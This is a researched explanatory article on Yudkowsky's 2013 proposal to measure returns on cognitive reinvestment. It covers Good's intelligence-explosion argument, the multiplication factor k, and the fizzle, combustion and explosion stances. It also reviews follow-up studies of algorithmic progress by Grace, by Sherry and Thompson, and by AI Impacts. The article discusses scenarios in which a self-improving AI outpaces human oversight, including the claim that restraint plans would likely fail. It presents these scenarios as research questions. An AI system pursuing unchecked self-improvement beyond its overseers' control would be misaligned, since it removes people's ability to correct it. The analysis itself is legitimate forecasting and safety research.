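# Measuring returns on cognitive reinvestment: the research programme proposed in 2013 and what became of it

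## What are returns on cognitive reinvestment, and why try to measure them?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still, in a cycle that keeps speeding up. Whether it could happen depends largely on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further thinking ability improves by using existing thinking ability to produce more of it. If the returns are high, each improvement leads to a bigger or quicker one. If they are low, the process starts but dies away, and AI research continues at whatever pace people and their budgets can sustain.

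The phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the post announcing it, *New report* (2013), Yudkowsky asked whether the cycle of reinvestment would "die out or blow up" and said he hoped economists would take up the problem.

### Good's argument

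The idea of the explosion is much older. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that an explosion would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to work on designing a better one.

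Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument premise by premise and identified the crucial step, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This might be false. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might yield only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series would be better than its designer, as Good supposed, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

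### What reinvestment buys

Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways an AI could use its thinking ability to gain more of it. It could obtain more computing power and run a larger mind or more minds. It could design faster computers, so that the same mind thinks more quickly. Or it could improve the algorithms it uses to think.

The first two channels work through hardware and the third through software. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on AI systems, counted in elementary arithmetic operations. Hardware progress supplies more compute for the same money or in less time, while software progress gets more out of a fixed amount of compute. Chess provides an example of software progress. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, performed 11.8 billion operations a second and was rated around 2,700 on the Elo scale, which ranks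 players by their results. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor performing 2.4 billion operations a second. It was some 500 Elo points stronger with about a fifth of the computing speed, and a player with that lead can expect to score about 95 per cent of the available game points. The ratio is rough because the two machines were built so differently, but better hardware plainly cannot explain the gain.

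Reinvestment also has to continue. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, illustrates this with a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond, and spends the $500 it pays him annually. He has used his earnings to raise his income only once, so his cumulative income grows by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. If he had kept using the interest to buy more bonds, his wealth would have grown exponentially. Yudkowsky thought that chip engineers resembled this man. They used computers at work, but he guessed that giving them machines from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time of chip performance from 18 months to perhaps 17. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky, who admitted that he was guessing, replied that Intel would link many old machines together and hardly notice the cost.

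### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky represented the size of the return with k, a symbol he borrowed from nuclear engineering. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made critical fission reaction at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

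It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. For the prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The length of a round therefore matters as much as the return on it. An AI's rounds are long if it must wait for a new chip factory and short if it can rewrite its own code or rent more machines. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the investor can keep reinvesting, the second is far better, because it compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year.

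Yudkowsky uses the chain reaction as an illustration, not an argument by analogy, and remarks in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance roughly when his pile would go critical. In 2013, nobody understood nearly as well how thinking ability responds to added resources.

### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI into three stances by the value of k. He warned that these stances are points on a spectrum, and that the spectrum reduces several variables to one.

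If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Most interesting problems require a search through exponentially many possibilities, so exponentially more computing produces only steady gains. An AI that spends w units of work on improving itself gets back log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets back log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the first return is 6.908, reinvestment raises it to 6.915, and the next round adds less than 0.00001.

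Chess programs gain a roughly constant number of Elo points each time their computing power doubles. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites 2022 work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware gave linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains Elo steadily improves exponentially when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers made the general point that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Anyone who reports a rate of return therefore has to state the units and explain why they matter.

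The second stance, with k just above 1, is "intelligence combustion". World output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, even though clever people keep reinvesting what they discover. On this view, there is no reason to expect a different pattern when computers do the thinking instead of human brains, and no single AI will matter much beside an economy of seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, but added that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair account. Growth could still be fast under combustion. Hanson forecast that the world economy would double in a month to a year, compared with about fifteen years at the time.

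Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the matter on a blog in 2008, and later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson 2011) describes the disputed claim as that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a far larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson distrusted abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases, while Yudkowsky was wary of relying on trends from a world in which every researcher had a human brain.

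Yudkowsky's stance is the third, "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1 and short rounds. He argues that people could never use the gains from farming, science and computers to give themselves larger brains, quicker neurons or better neural algorithms, whereas an AI could. He also argues that human evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls that argument "incredibly oversimplified", and the pace at which natural selection improved brains is only indirect evidence of how hard engineers, or AIs, would find it to improve software.

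Which stance is right matters for policy. If AI systems can only improve slowly, there is little point in designing one that holds itself back so that its programmers can check each step. Under combustion, the upheaval is enormous, but people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky thought that in an explosion, plans that depend on people noticing what an AI is doing and restraining it would probably fail. Precedent will not settle which stance is right, because the historical record contains exponential, linear and logarithmic growth, and each side can find a case that supports it.

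### Moore's law folded in on itself

A simple model shows how much the size of the return matters. Moore's law, loosely stated, is that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Human researchers achieved those doublings with brains that ran at a constant speed. If the researchers were instead software running on the computers they design, the first doubling would still take 18 months. They would then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of research would take 9 calendar months, and the following two doublings would take 4.5 and 2.25 months. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36, so in the model the speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

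Let y be the thinking time the researchers have accumulated, and let computing speed be e^y. Thinking time now passes at the speed of the computers, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. Computing speed is therefore 1/(C − t), which grows without limit as the date t approaches C. Chalmers traces this "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

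In the model, Moore's law depends on research time, not calendar time. Past data cannot separate the two, since they have always advanced together for human researchers, but it is hard to see why chips should improve with the passage of time rather than the work of engineers. Factories, instruments and robots also speed up along with the researchers in the model. Yudkowsky called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic" when he presented it in 2008, and Hanson complained in the comments that it left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. The infinity is also physically impossible. By 2013 Yudkowsky doubted that the scenario mattered much in practice, since he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed.

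The arithmetic also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Suppose instead that each doubling takes d times as much thinking as the one before. Since the researchers' speed doubles each time, each doubling lasts d/2 times as long as the previous one. If d is below 2, the total time for all the doublings is 36/(2 − d) months.

| Work for each doubling, relative to the last (d) | First four doublings, in months | Time until speed becomes infinite |
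|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 36 months |
| 1.5 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 72 months |
| 1.9 | 18, 17.1, 16.2, 15.4 | 30 years |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | never: steady exponential growth |
| 2.5 | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | never: growth slows |

If each doubling of computer speed takes 50% more work than the one before, the explosion comes three years later. If the work doubles each time, there is no explosion, and speed keeps doubling at regular intervals, as under an ordinary Moore's law.

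The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same boundary. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he tried weaker and weaker links between accumulated knowledge and computing speed. Runaway growth slowed to exponential growth only when speed rose in proportion to knowledge, which is the case d = 2. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he solved dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), whose solution becomes infinite at time n. An exponent of 1.1 puts that date 10 units of time away, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it 100 away. The date moves later as the exponent falls towards 1, but it remains finite for any exponent above 1.

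Economists call that exponent an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If one per cent more accumulated research makes computers two per cent faster, the elasticity is 2 and the closed loop grows faster than exponentially. At 1 it grows exponentially, and at one half it keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. Later researchers have tried to estimate the corresponding number for AI software, which they call r. For chips, Yudkowsky says that Intel's investment in research and factories rose exponentially but that its processors' computing power doubled in less time, which would suggest an elasticity above 1. However, he doesn't give either doubling time, and Intel's budget excludes contributions from its suppliers and universities.

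## What did the 2013 paper ask researchers to find out?

The evidence available in 2013 was typically incomplete, as with the missing Intel figures. Yudkowsky lists a dozen observations that might bear on the returns to cognitive reinvestment, and they suggest very different growth rates.

| What went in | What came out | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for a fixed chess program, growing exponentially | Elo rating, growing linearly | Logarithmic |
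| Scientific papers, doubling about every 27 years | Roughly the same amount of progress each year | Logarithmic |
| World investment, growing exponentially | World output, growing exponentially | Roughly proportional |
| Intel's spending on research and factories, growing exponentially | Processor power, doubling in less time than the spending | More than proportional |

The entry for science rests on a rough judgement. If the number of papers doubles every 27 years, it nearly triples in 40, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen's figures for total-factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Its growth in the United States fell from 0.75 per cent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 per cent afterwards. Yudkowsky suspects that social factors dilute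 the average scientist's contribution as fast as new scientists arrive, but he also mentions a less cynical explanation, that the easy discoveries came first. The difference matters because AIs doing research might avoid the social problem but would still face the harder discoveries.

The list also includes the pace of human evolution. Yudkowsky concludes that no "Grand Growth Rule" covers all these cases. He also rejects predicting the curve for AI from how often each kind of curve occurs. Most of the processes behaved regularly over time, so each curve probably reflects how that process works, and a good theory has to fit all the observations. He therefore wanted researchers to look for causal growth curves, which relate cumulative investment to output. For chess, this would mean modelling a program's strength as a function of its computing power and the hours engineers had spent on its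 algorithms, instead of plotting strength against the year. Economists call such underlying causes "microfoundations".

### Trends or causes

Yudkowsky illustrates the need for causes with a 2001 conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same Moore's law curve. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the curve past the point where there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that those minds would keep Moore's law going. He seemed to think that the difficulty of improving chips would grow at the same rate as their designers' ability. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, though he notes that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

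There is a reasonable case for sticking to the trend, because anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of improving it or the "knowledge" it takes. A theorist who is free to invent such quantities can reach almost any conclusion. Yudkowsky answers with an extreme example, in which researchers think a million times faster, as physics should allow because neurons are so slow. They would live through the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours, and it is hard to believe that they would still need 18 calendar months to design the next generation of chips. But the example speeds up only thinking, and chipmakers also have to run experiments and build factories. The trend would probably shift, but the example doesn't show by how much.

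Yudkowsky also argues that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would imply that human engineers should have made less than exponential progress. This is true only if their research effort was constant. If each doubling of chip speed took twice as much research as the one before, the closed loop would grow only exponentially, but human engineers could still have produced Moore's law by doubling their cumulative research every 18 months. Yudkowsky thinks they got better returns than this because Intel's spending grew more slowly than its chips' power. He cites a remark by Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, that Intel does not employ 343 million people, which is presumably how many it would have if its staff had grown in line with its chips' power. But he also suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with what the industry expected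 from Moore's law. In that case chips could have improved smoothly despite large changes in difficulty, and he did not know how to check this with the available data.

Yudkowsky presents the wider dispute as a conflict between two respectable ideas. One is the "outside view", from experimental psychology. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's shopping in detail. The other is the Lucas critique, from economics. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, economists observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters should model whatever stays the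 same when policy changes. Yudkowsky considers a trend produced by researchers with human brains to be as fragile as the Phillips curve.

Hanson took the outside view. In a 2008 post he listed four past transitions to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From these he projected that after the next transition, the doubling time would be a week to a month. Yudkowsky objected that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different comparison. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky could compare two causal models by their simplicity and their fit to the evidence, but he had no procedure for choosing between two sets of precedents. He conceded that complicated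 models are hard to fit to limited data.

Hanson's model of an AI economy contained software copies of human brains, so adding computers added workers. It left out faster, larger and better-designed minds, and Yudkowsky thought this would bias its forecasts downwards. After reading a draft of the paper, Hanson replied that he did not consider those effects negligible, but that every model has to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky agreed in general, but still thought the bias in this case was predictable.

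### The three steps

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to estimate the return for an agent that tries to improve itself as fast as it can, facing no obstacles beyond those that already exist. He treated whether a government might stop it, or its designers might make it hold back, as separate questions. He feared that if the questions were combined, people would argue in circles, dismissing an intelligence explosion because regulators would prevent it and dismissing weak regulation because an explosion is impossible.

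**Step One** is to formalise each person's stance separately. A researcher would turn the stance into growth curves precise enough to calculate their consequences, state which curves the person thinks history has ruled out, and list any further assumptions about how regular the curves are or how they constrain one another. The fizzle stance, for example, holds that returns are logarithmic. Applied to chips, it implies that Intel's exponentially growing investment should have made processors faster by only a constant amount each year, but their speed grew exponentially. A defender could say that the logarithm applies to reasoning ability and not to operations per second, but would then have to explain how to measure reasoning ability and why it behaves differently.

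**Step Two** is to combine all the stances into one model, built from a shared set of possible curves. This step would mainly produce a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which historical observations people have raised against each assumption. The researchers would not yet try to decide which stance was right.

**Step Three** is to work out what someone who knew all the evidence should believe. The researchers would start with a range of models broad enough to contain something like the truth, and give more initial weight to simple and regular ones. They would then use Bayes' rule to update the weights with the historical record, raising the probability of models that predicted what happened and lowering the rest. Sampling from the updated range would give a probability for each possible outcome. They would also alter or remove parts of the model to see how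 much the answers changed.

The forecast includes every combination of curves that history has not ruled out, rather than only the one that best fits the past. Moore's law provides a check on this method. If the method cannot reproduce even that much regularity and its forecasts vary widely, the starting assumptions are too loose or the researchers are learning too little from the data.

Yudkowsky expected even a successful Step Three to deliver only a few crude answers, mostly yes or no. Macroeconomists, for comparison, have many formal models and still disagree about basic policy. He thought the main benefit would be to expose assumptions hidden in informal arguments. He also expected the answer to be that an intelligence explosion would happen, and admitted that if a credible model predicted otherwise, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

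### The nine questions

A question was worth studying, in Yudkowsky's view, if the answer could change someone's plans and research had some chance of finding it. He thought that three questions might meet both conditions:

1. **Could an AI that is less capable than a human, but can modify itself more easily, start an intelligence explosion?** The answer affects how early people should start to worry. Yudkowsky guessed that it would take much more than an improved optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, but much less than an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann working at high speed on many problems in parallel.
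2. **How steep is the self-improvement curve near human level?** Progress might be very fast at that point. Alternatively, the AI might have used up the easy improvements on the way there, or human researchers might have done most of the work. This determines whether the world would have time to react once human-level AI was obvious to everyone.
3. **Would the early stages of growth be smooth or jerky?** If growth is smooth enough, a promising system that is improving slowly is less of a concern. Fermi's pile was not smooth enough in this sense. Its behaviour was physically continuous, but a slight increase in k could have made it run out of control.

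Yudkowsky already had an opinion on the next three. He wanted formal arguments because they might persuade academics new to the subject, and because discovering that he was wrong would be especially valuable.

4. **Is human intelligence the limit of what is possible?**
5. **Is Good's argument sound?** In other words, would there be an unprecedented rise in intelligence that reached far beyond the human level before it ran out?
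6. **Would an explosion be local or global?** It might happen inside one AI project, or across an economy in which many projects traded with one another and none pulled far ahead.

He also wanted to know the answers to three more questions, but doubted that strong data would be available or that growth curves would help much:

7. **How much time remains before ordinary progress produces a general AI?** In 1988, Moravec calculated how much computing power would match a human brain. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, some years ahead of his forecast, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's median date for an intelligence explosion was 45 years away from Shulman's, and both men considered themselves very uncertain.
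8. **How valuable are smarter researchers to an AI project, compared with a thousand times as much computing power?**
9. **What is the top warning sign that a particular AI project is about to take off?**

Showing that nobody can know the answer would also count as a result. If every plausible model made an outcome depend on something nobody could measure, people would have good reason to prepare for several outcomes and to distrust confident forecasts.

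### Can a curve describe intelligence?

Yudkowsky argues that researchers can study the growth of intelligence without first defining it, by working with quantities that people can observe. He compares demanding a definition first to asking early scientists what they meant by "fire". They could point to the hot, bright stuff coming out of burning sticks. If they had defined fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, they would have built a false theory into the question. He does define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means finding rare good solutions among many possibilities, with little computation, in many different fields. But he admits that this definition does not correspond closely to anything in the historical record.

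A precise definition can also settle the question on irrelevant grounds. Under one 2010 proposal, a program counted as self-improving only if it raised its own Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that could produce it. In an isolated, deterministic program, that complexity can grow no faster than the logarithm of time, which seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. But a program could design better chips without raising its Kolmogorov complexity.

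Using k is harder to defend, because it means treating intelligence as a single quantity. An AI might earn high returns on programming and low returns on laboratory science, or high returns up to human level and low ones beyond it. The method partly allows for this, since each stance can have its own measures of investment and output. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI could start an intelligence explosion by being very good at computer science even if it were poor at charming people. But questions 2 and 4 refer to a human level as if it were one point on a scale, and an AI that is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others has no single place on that scale.

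A blogger at Econlib (2013), reacting to the book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, objected that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. He added that even very clever people who spend their lives studying intelligence do not seem to become any cleverer. That is weak evidence about AI, because those people cannot redesign their brains. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI's improvements to its own code would eventually reach a limit. He argues that this limit is unlikely to be just above the human level, since people use brains that evolved for other purposes and reason badly on many psychological tests. How high the limit is remains unknown, but a process that levelled off far above human ability would still be an intelligence explosion in practice.

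### Reception and follow-up

Yudkowsky announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, where many of the comments were about its style. One reader thought a competent technical writer could turn it into a journal submission in about a week. Another said most of it read like a blog post, and also found a mistake in the formula for the fizzle, which was then a sum of repeated logarithms and did not converge. That reader was also unsure what units cognitive work should be measured in. The September 2013 revision has a formula that converges, but it still gives no units for cognitive work.

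Readers also argued at length about whether designing proteins is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast on every large instance. This bears on the fizzle stance, which assumes that useful searches become exponentially harder. Several readers replied that evolution and engineers rarely need the best possible solution, and that good ones may be much easier to find. Another reader proposed measuring how ability grows with team size by having teams of two, three and four chess players of known strength play many games, then working out a rating for each team.

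MIRI set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers and planned to publish its own work on the subject there first. Yudkowsky estimated that all three steps would take a PhD thesis or a team with serious funding, though Step One could be done in smaller pieces. MIRI would fund only work that offered a good chance of new answers for the money. Applicants needed some mathematical economics, enough statistics to avoid overfitting, and the ability to write up their results for publication. They also could not be strongly biased towards any conclusion, including that the matter was uncertain. They did not need to know the existing literature on intelligence explosions.

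MIRI was already moving its own effort elsewhere. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) gave priority to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that can improve itself while keeping humane values. Research on how AI would develop, or "strategic research", would receive a minority of the budget. Few people could do it well, and it was slow to win academic attention, whereas the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of one of MIRI's mathematical results within hours of its appearing online. Yudkowsky had called the returns question the first "open problem in Friendly AI", but MIRI's *2013 in Review* classed it as strategic research instead.

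MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists no Step One study among the year's publications. The web page for Yudkowsky's paper had received about 3,500 unique views, against 15,500 for the post "When Will AI Be Created?", although these figures exclude PDF downloads. The review recommended that MIRI describe open questions for other people to study instead of running large strategic projects itself. It also warned that ten PhD theses' worth of work might produce only a 2:1 update on an important strategic question, enough to move someone from 50 per cent confidence to 67 per cent. Other researchers built formal models in later years, but MIRI credited Yudkowsky's paper with making only one study possible. That study, which MIRI had to commission itself, was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, on how quickly software had improved.

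## How much of computing's past progress came from better software?

An AI that cannot get more or better chips can improve itself only through its software, so it matters how much software has contributed to progress in computing so far. Katja Grace tried to find out in her study of algorithmic progress for MIRI. MIRI's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* (2013) defines algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of computing hardware.

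In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) concluded that gains from software had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Most of the software gains came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. She thought the speed of past progress might be evidence of how fast an intelligence explosion would be. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an explosion might take about that long.

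Some of her data came from tests that ran different programs on the same computer, so any gain must have come from the software. For the rest, she estimated hardware's share from how much a program improves on a faster machine, then subtracted that from the overall improvement.

| Domain | Rate of progress | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 13 per cent less time each year, 2007–2009 | All of it, since the hardware did not change |
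| Chess and Go | Chess: 50 Elo points a year. Go: one handicap stone a year | About half, with very noisy estimates |
| Factoring large numbers | Record rose by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, because computing time per record rose about 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled roughly every year | Apparently all of it |
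| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Solving a Boolean satisfiability problem means finding out whether some combination of true-or-false choices meets a list of logical conditions. Programs compete to solve such problems, and Grace compared the best times on industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests. The 13 per cent in the table comes from two contests that used the same processors. Times fell by 36 per cent a year over the next two years, but the organisers had changed the machines. Her summary gives 5 to 15 per cent a year for these programs, but the averages in her tables are higher, at 12 to 29 per cent depending on the type of problem.

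Speed improved more on harder problems, rising by 24 per cent a year on those that had taken over 100 seconds and by 9 per cent on those that had taken less than a second. This suggests that progress on a problem slows as the problem becomes easier. Chance would produce some of the same pattern, though, because a problem that happened to take unusually long in one contest would probably be solved faster in the next.

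Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, as in production planning. The figure in the table comes from running versions of a commercial solver, CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, then, counted in doublings, a doubling every year is 150 per cent of the hardware gain. The satisfiability gain of 13 per cent a year is about 30 per cent of it. The range of 50 to 100 per cent is therefore a rough summary of domains that differ a lot.

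### How far the six domains can be trusted

Grace acknowledged that selection could bias her evidence. The fusion simulations come from a document that argued for more spending on simulation, and optimisation software attracted attention because it had improved so quickly. In one much-quoted production-planning example, calculations became 43 million times faster in 15 years, about 1,000-fold from processors and 43,000-fold from algorithms. She thought this example was very likely chosen to show a large gain. She trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, because the organisers choose the problems before they know how much progress will be made.

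Her own choice of domains has the same weakness. In the LessWrong discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one reader guessed that she had picked those with the most accessible data, "so as to start under the streetlight". The blog Bayesian Investor (2017) listed sorting, database queries and compilers among the areas she might have examined. Another LessWrong reader suggested web browsers, where, on the same hardware, a 2012 version of Chrome ran one JavaScript test 134 times as fast as the first release of Firefox from ten years earlier. That is a doubling about every 17 months, which several large companies had spent heavily to achieve. But a third reader suspected that much of the gain came from applying known techniques to a new language.

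Machine learning is the domain closest to today's AI, and the one where the 2013 data became outdated fastest. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in a May 2012 working paper that the best language and vision programs tended to plateau well below human ability. By that October, Geoffrey Hinton's team had cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest to 15 per cent, compared with about 25 for everyone else. Yann LeCun, who had developed the underlying method years earlier, credited an extremely efficient implementation on graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying tricks. It's hard to say how much of that gain came from software. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace later co-founded, repeated her headline estimate "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), and noted that machine learning had advanced much more since. Estimates for neural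 networks remain very uncertain, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

The report's largest gap, for Yudkowsky's purposes, is that it measures almost nothing but outputs. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces. But even for a chess program with a single author, nobody knows how many hours the author spent or how many of the ideas came from other people. One of her few figures for effort is the US Department of Defense's budget for biometrics, which doubled to $770 million between 2007 and 2011. Without such figures for the other domains, she could measure how fast software had improved but not the return on the work.

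### A larger sample

Sherry and Thompson (2021), two MIT researchers with no connection to MIRI's programme, addressed the selection problem in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They took their list of problems from 57 textbooks and traced each one's history through more than 1,137 research papers, which gave them 113 "algorithm families", each a group of methods for solving the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if, in the worst case, its number of steps rose less steeply with the size of the input.

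One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 a newer method took about n steps, which is a trillion times fewer for a list of a million numbers. No later method can take fewer than about n steps, because any method has to read the whole list.

Around half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because someone found a way to avoid an exponentially growing search. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms compared better with hardware on larger problems. For inputs of a thousand items, 18 per cent of families had improved faster than hardware, and the median family had improved by 6 per cent a year. For a billion items, 43 per cent had improved faster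 than hardware, and the median improvement was 28 per cent a year.

Sherry and Thompson also found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, whereas Grace had found mostly small ones. The two results are compatible. A new method that changes how computation grows with input size is bound to appear as a jump, while the programs in Grace's contests also benefited from many smaller refinements that Sherry and Thompson did not count. Their sample leaves out methods that give approximate answers, so we can infer little from it about chess programs or neural networks.

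In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Some methods had already reached the theoretical limit. In other families, the easy discoveries may have come first, or researchers may have moved on to approximate methods. Sherry and Thompson could not tell which explanation mattered most, and like Grace, they did not measure research effort.

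### AI Impacts and its agenda

According to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, Grace founded AI Impacts with Paul Christiano in 2014 as a nonprofit that studies questions about the future of AI whose answers could affect people's decisions. One of its first research agendas, *Research topic*, concerned how AI progress depends on hardware and software. The group thought the question important and tractable, but knew of little work on it.

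The agenda proposed a model borrowed from economics. It plots the quality of hardware on one axis and the quality of software on the other. An indifference curve joins all the combinations that give the same performance, such as a clever program on a slow machine and a crude program on a fast one. At any given time, the usable combinations form a rectangle bounded by the best hardware and the best software people have. The rectangle grows as both improve, and human-level AI becomes possible when its corner touches the curve for human-level performance.

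How far an AI can improve itself on fixed hardware depends on the shape of the curve. If software can substitute freely for hardware, the AI can improve a lot by rewriting its code, but if a task needs more hardware than the AI has, no rewriting will be enough. AI Impacts listed several ways the model could be wrong. For example, performance might depend on which kinds of hardware and software people build, so that neither has a meaningful "level".

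The agenda gave each project a rough estimate of the hours it would take and a value out of ten. The highest-rated project, at nine, was to have an AI researcher take a problem from 1980s research and solve it again with modern methods on 1980s hardware. It would take about 2,000 hours, or a year's full-time work. The reverse project, also 2,000 hours, would test how well someone who knew only the methods of the 1970s or 1980s could do with modern machines. The group suggested that students might be suitable if their education was "incomplete in the right ways". Shorter projects included 100 hours of separating the effects of hardware and software in existing performance records and 20 hours of interviewing AI researchers.

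AI Impacts said that Grace's 2013 report covered part of the 100-hour project, and named no completed work on the others. Later experiments with chess programs addressed some of the same questions as the 2,000-hour projects, but took much less work because they reused existing programs instead of asking researchers to write new ones. AI Impacts' best-known later work was on other topics, and included a study of sudden jumps in technology. By July 2022 the organisation had received more than $700,000 from three funders. In late November 2026, it listed Grace as its only researcher, along with two support staff and 18 past contributors, including Christiano. It is now based at MIRI.

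### Old chess programs and new machines

Chess suits this kind of experiment because one rating scale covers decades of play and many of the old programs still run. Yudkowsky's comparison of Deep Blue with Deep Rybka 3, which was far stronger on a desktop computer that he put at a fifth of the speed, already pointed to a large gain from software. That fraction is doubtful because his figure of 2.4 billion operations a second appears to be the clock speed of one processor core, and the machine that Grace identifies in the ratings data had four. The number of chess positions examined per second is better evidence. Deep Blue examined 200 million, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*, whose author's home PC, similar in age to Rybka's, managed 4.45 million. Rybka must therefore have made much better use of each position.

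To work out software's share of the 50 points a year, Grace needed to know how many points faster hardware adds. Chess enthusiasts usually say about 60 for each doubling of speed. If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points. But a 2008 change of test machines suggested that each doubling adds only 0 to 30 points. An older estimate of 200 points for each sixfold increase, or 77 per doubling, would leave almost no room for software progress between 1978 and 1989, which Grace considered implausible.

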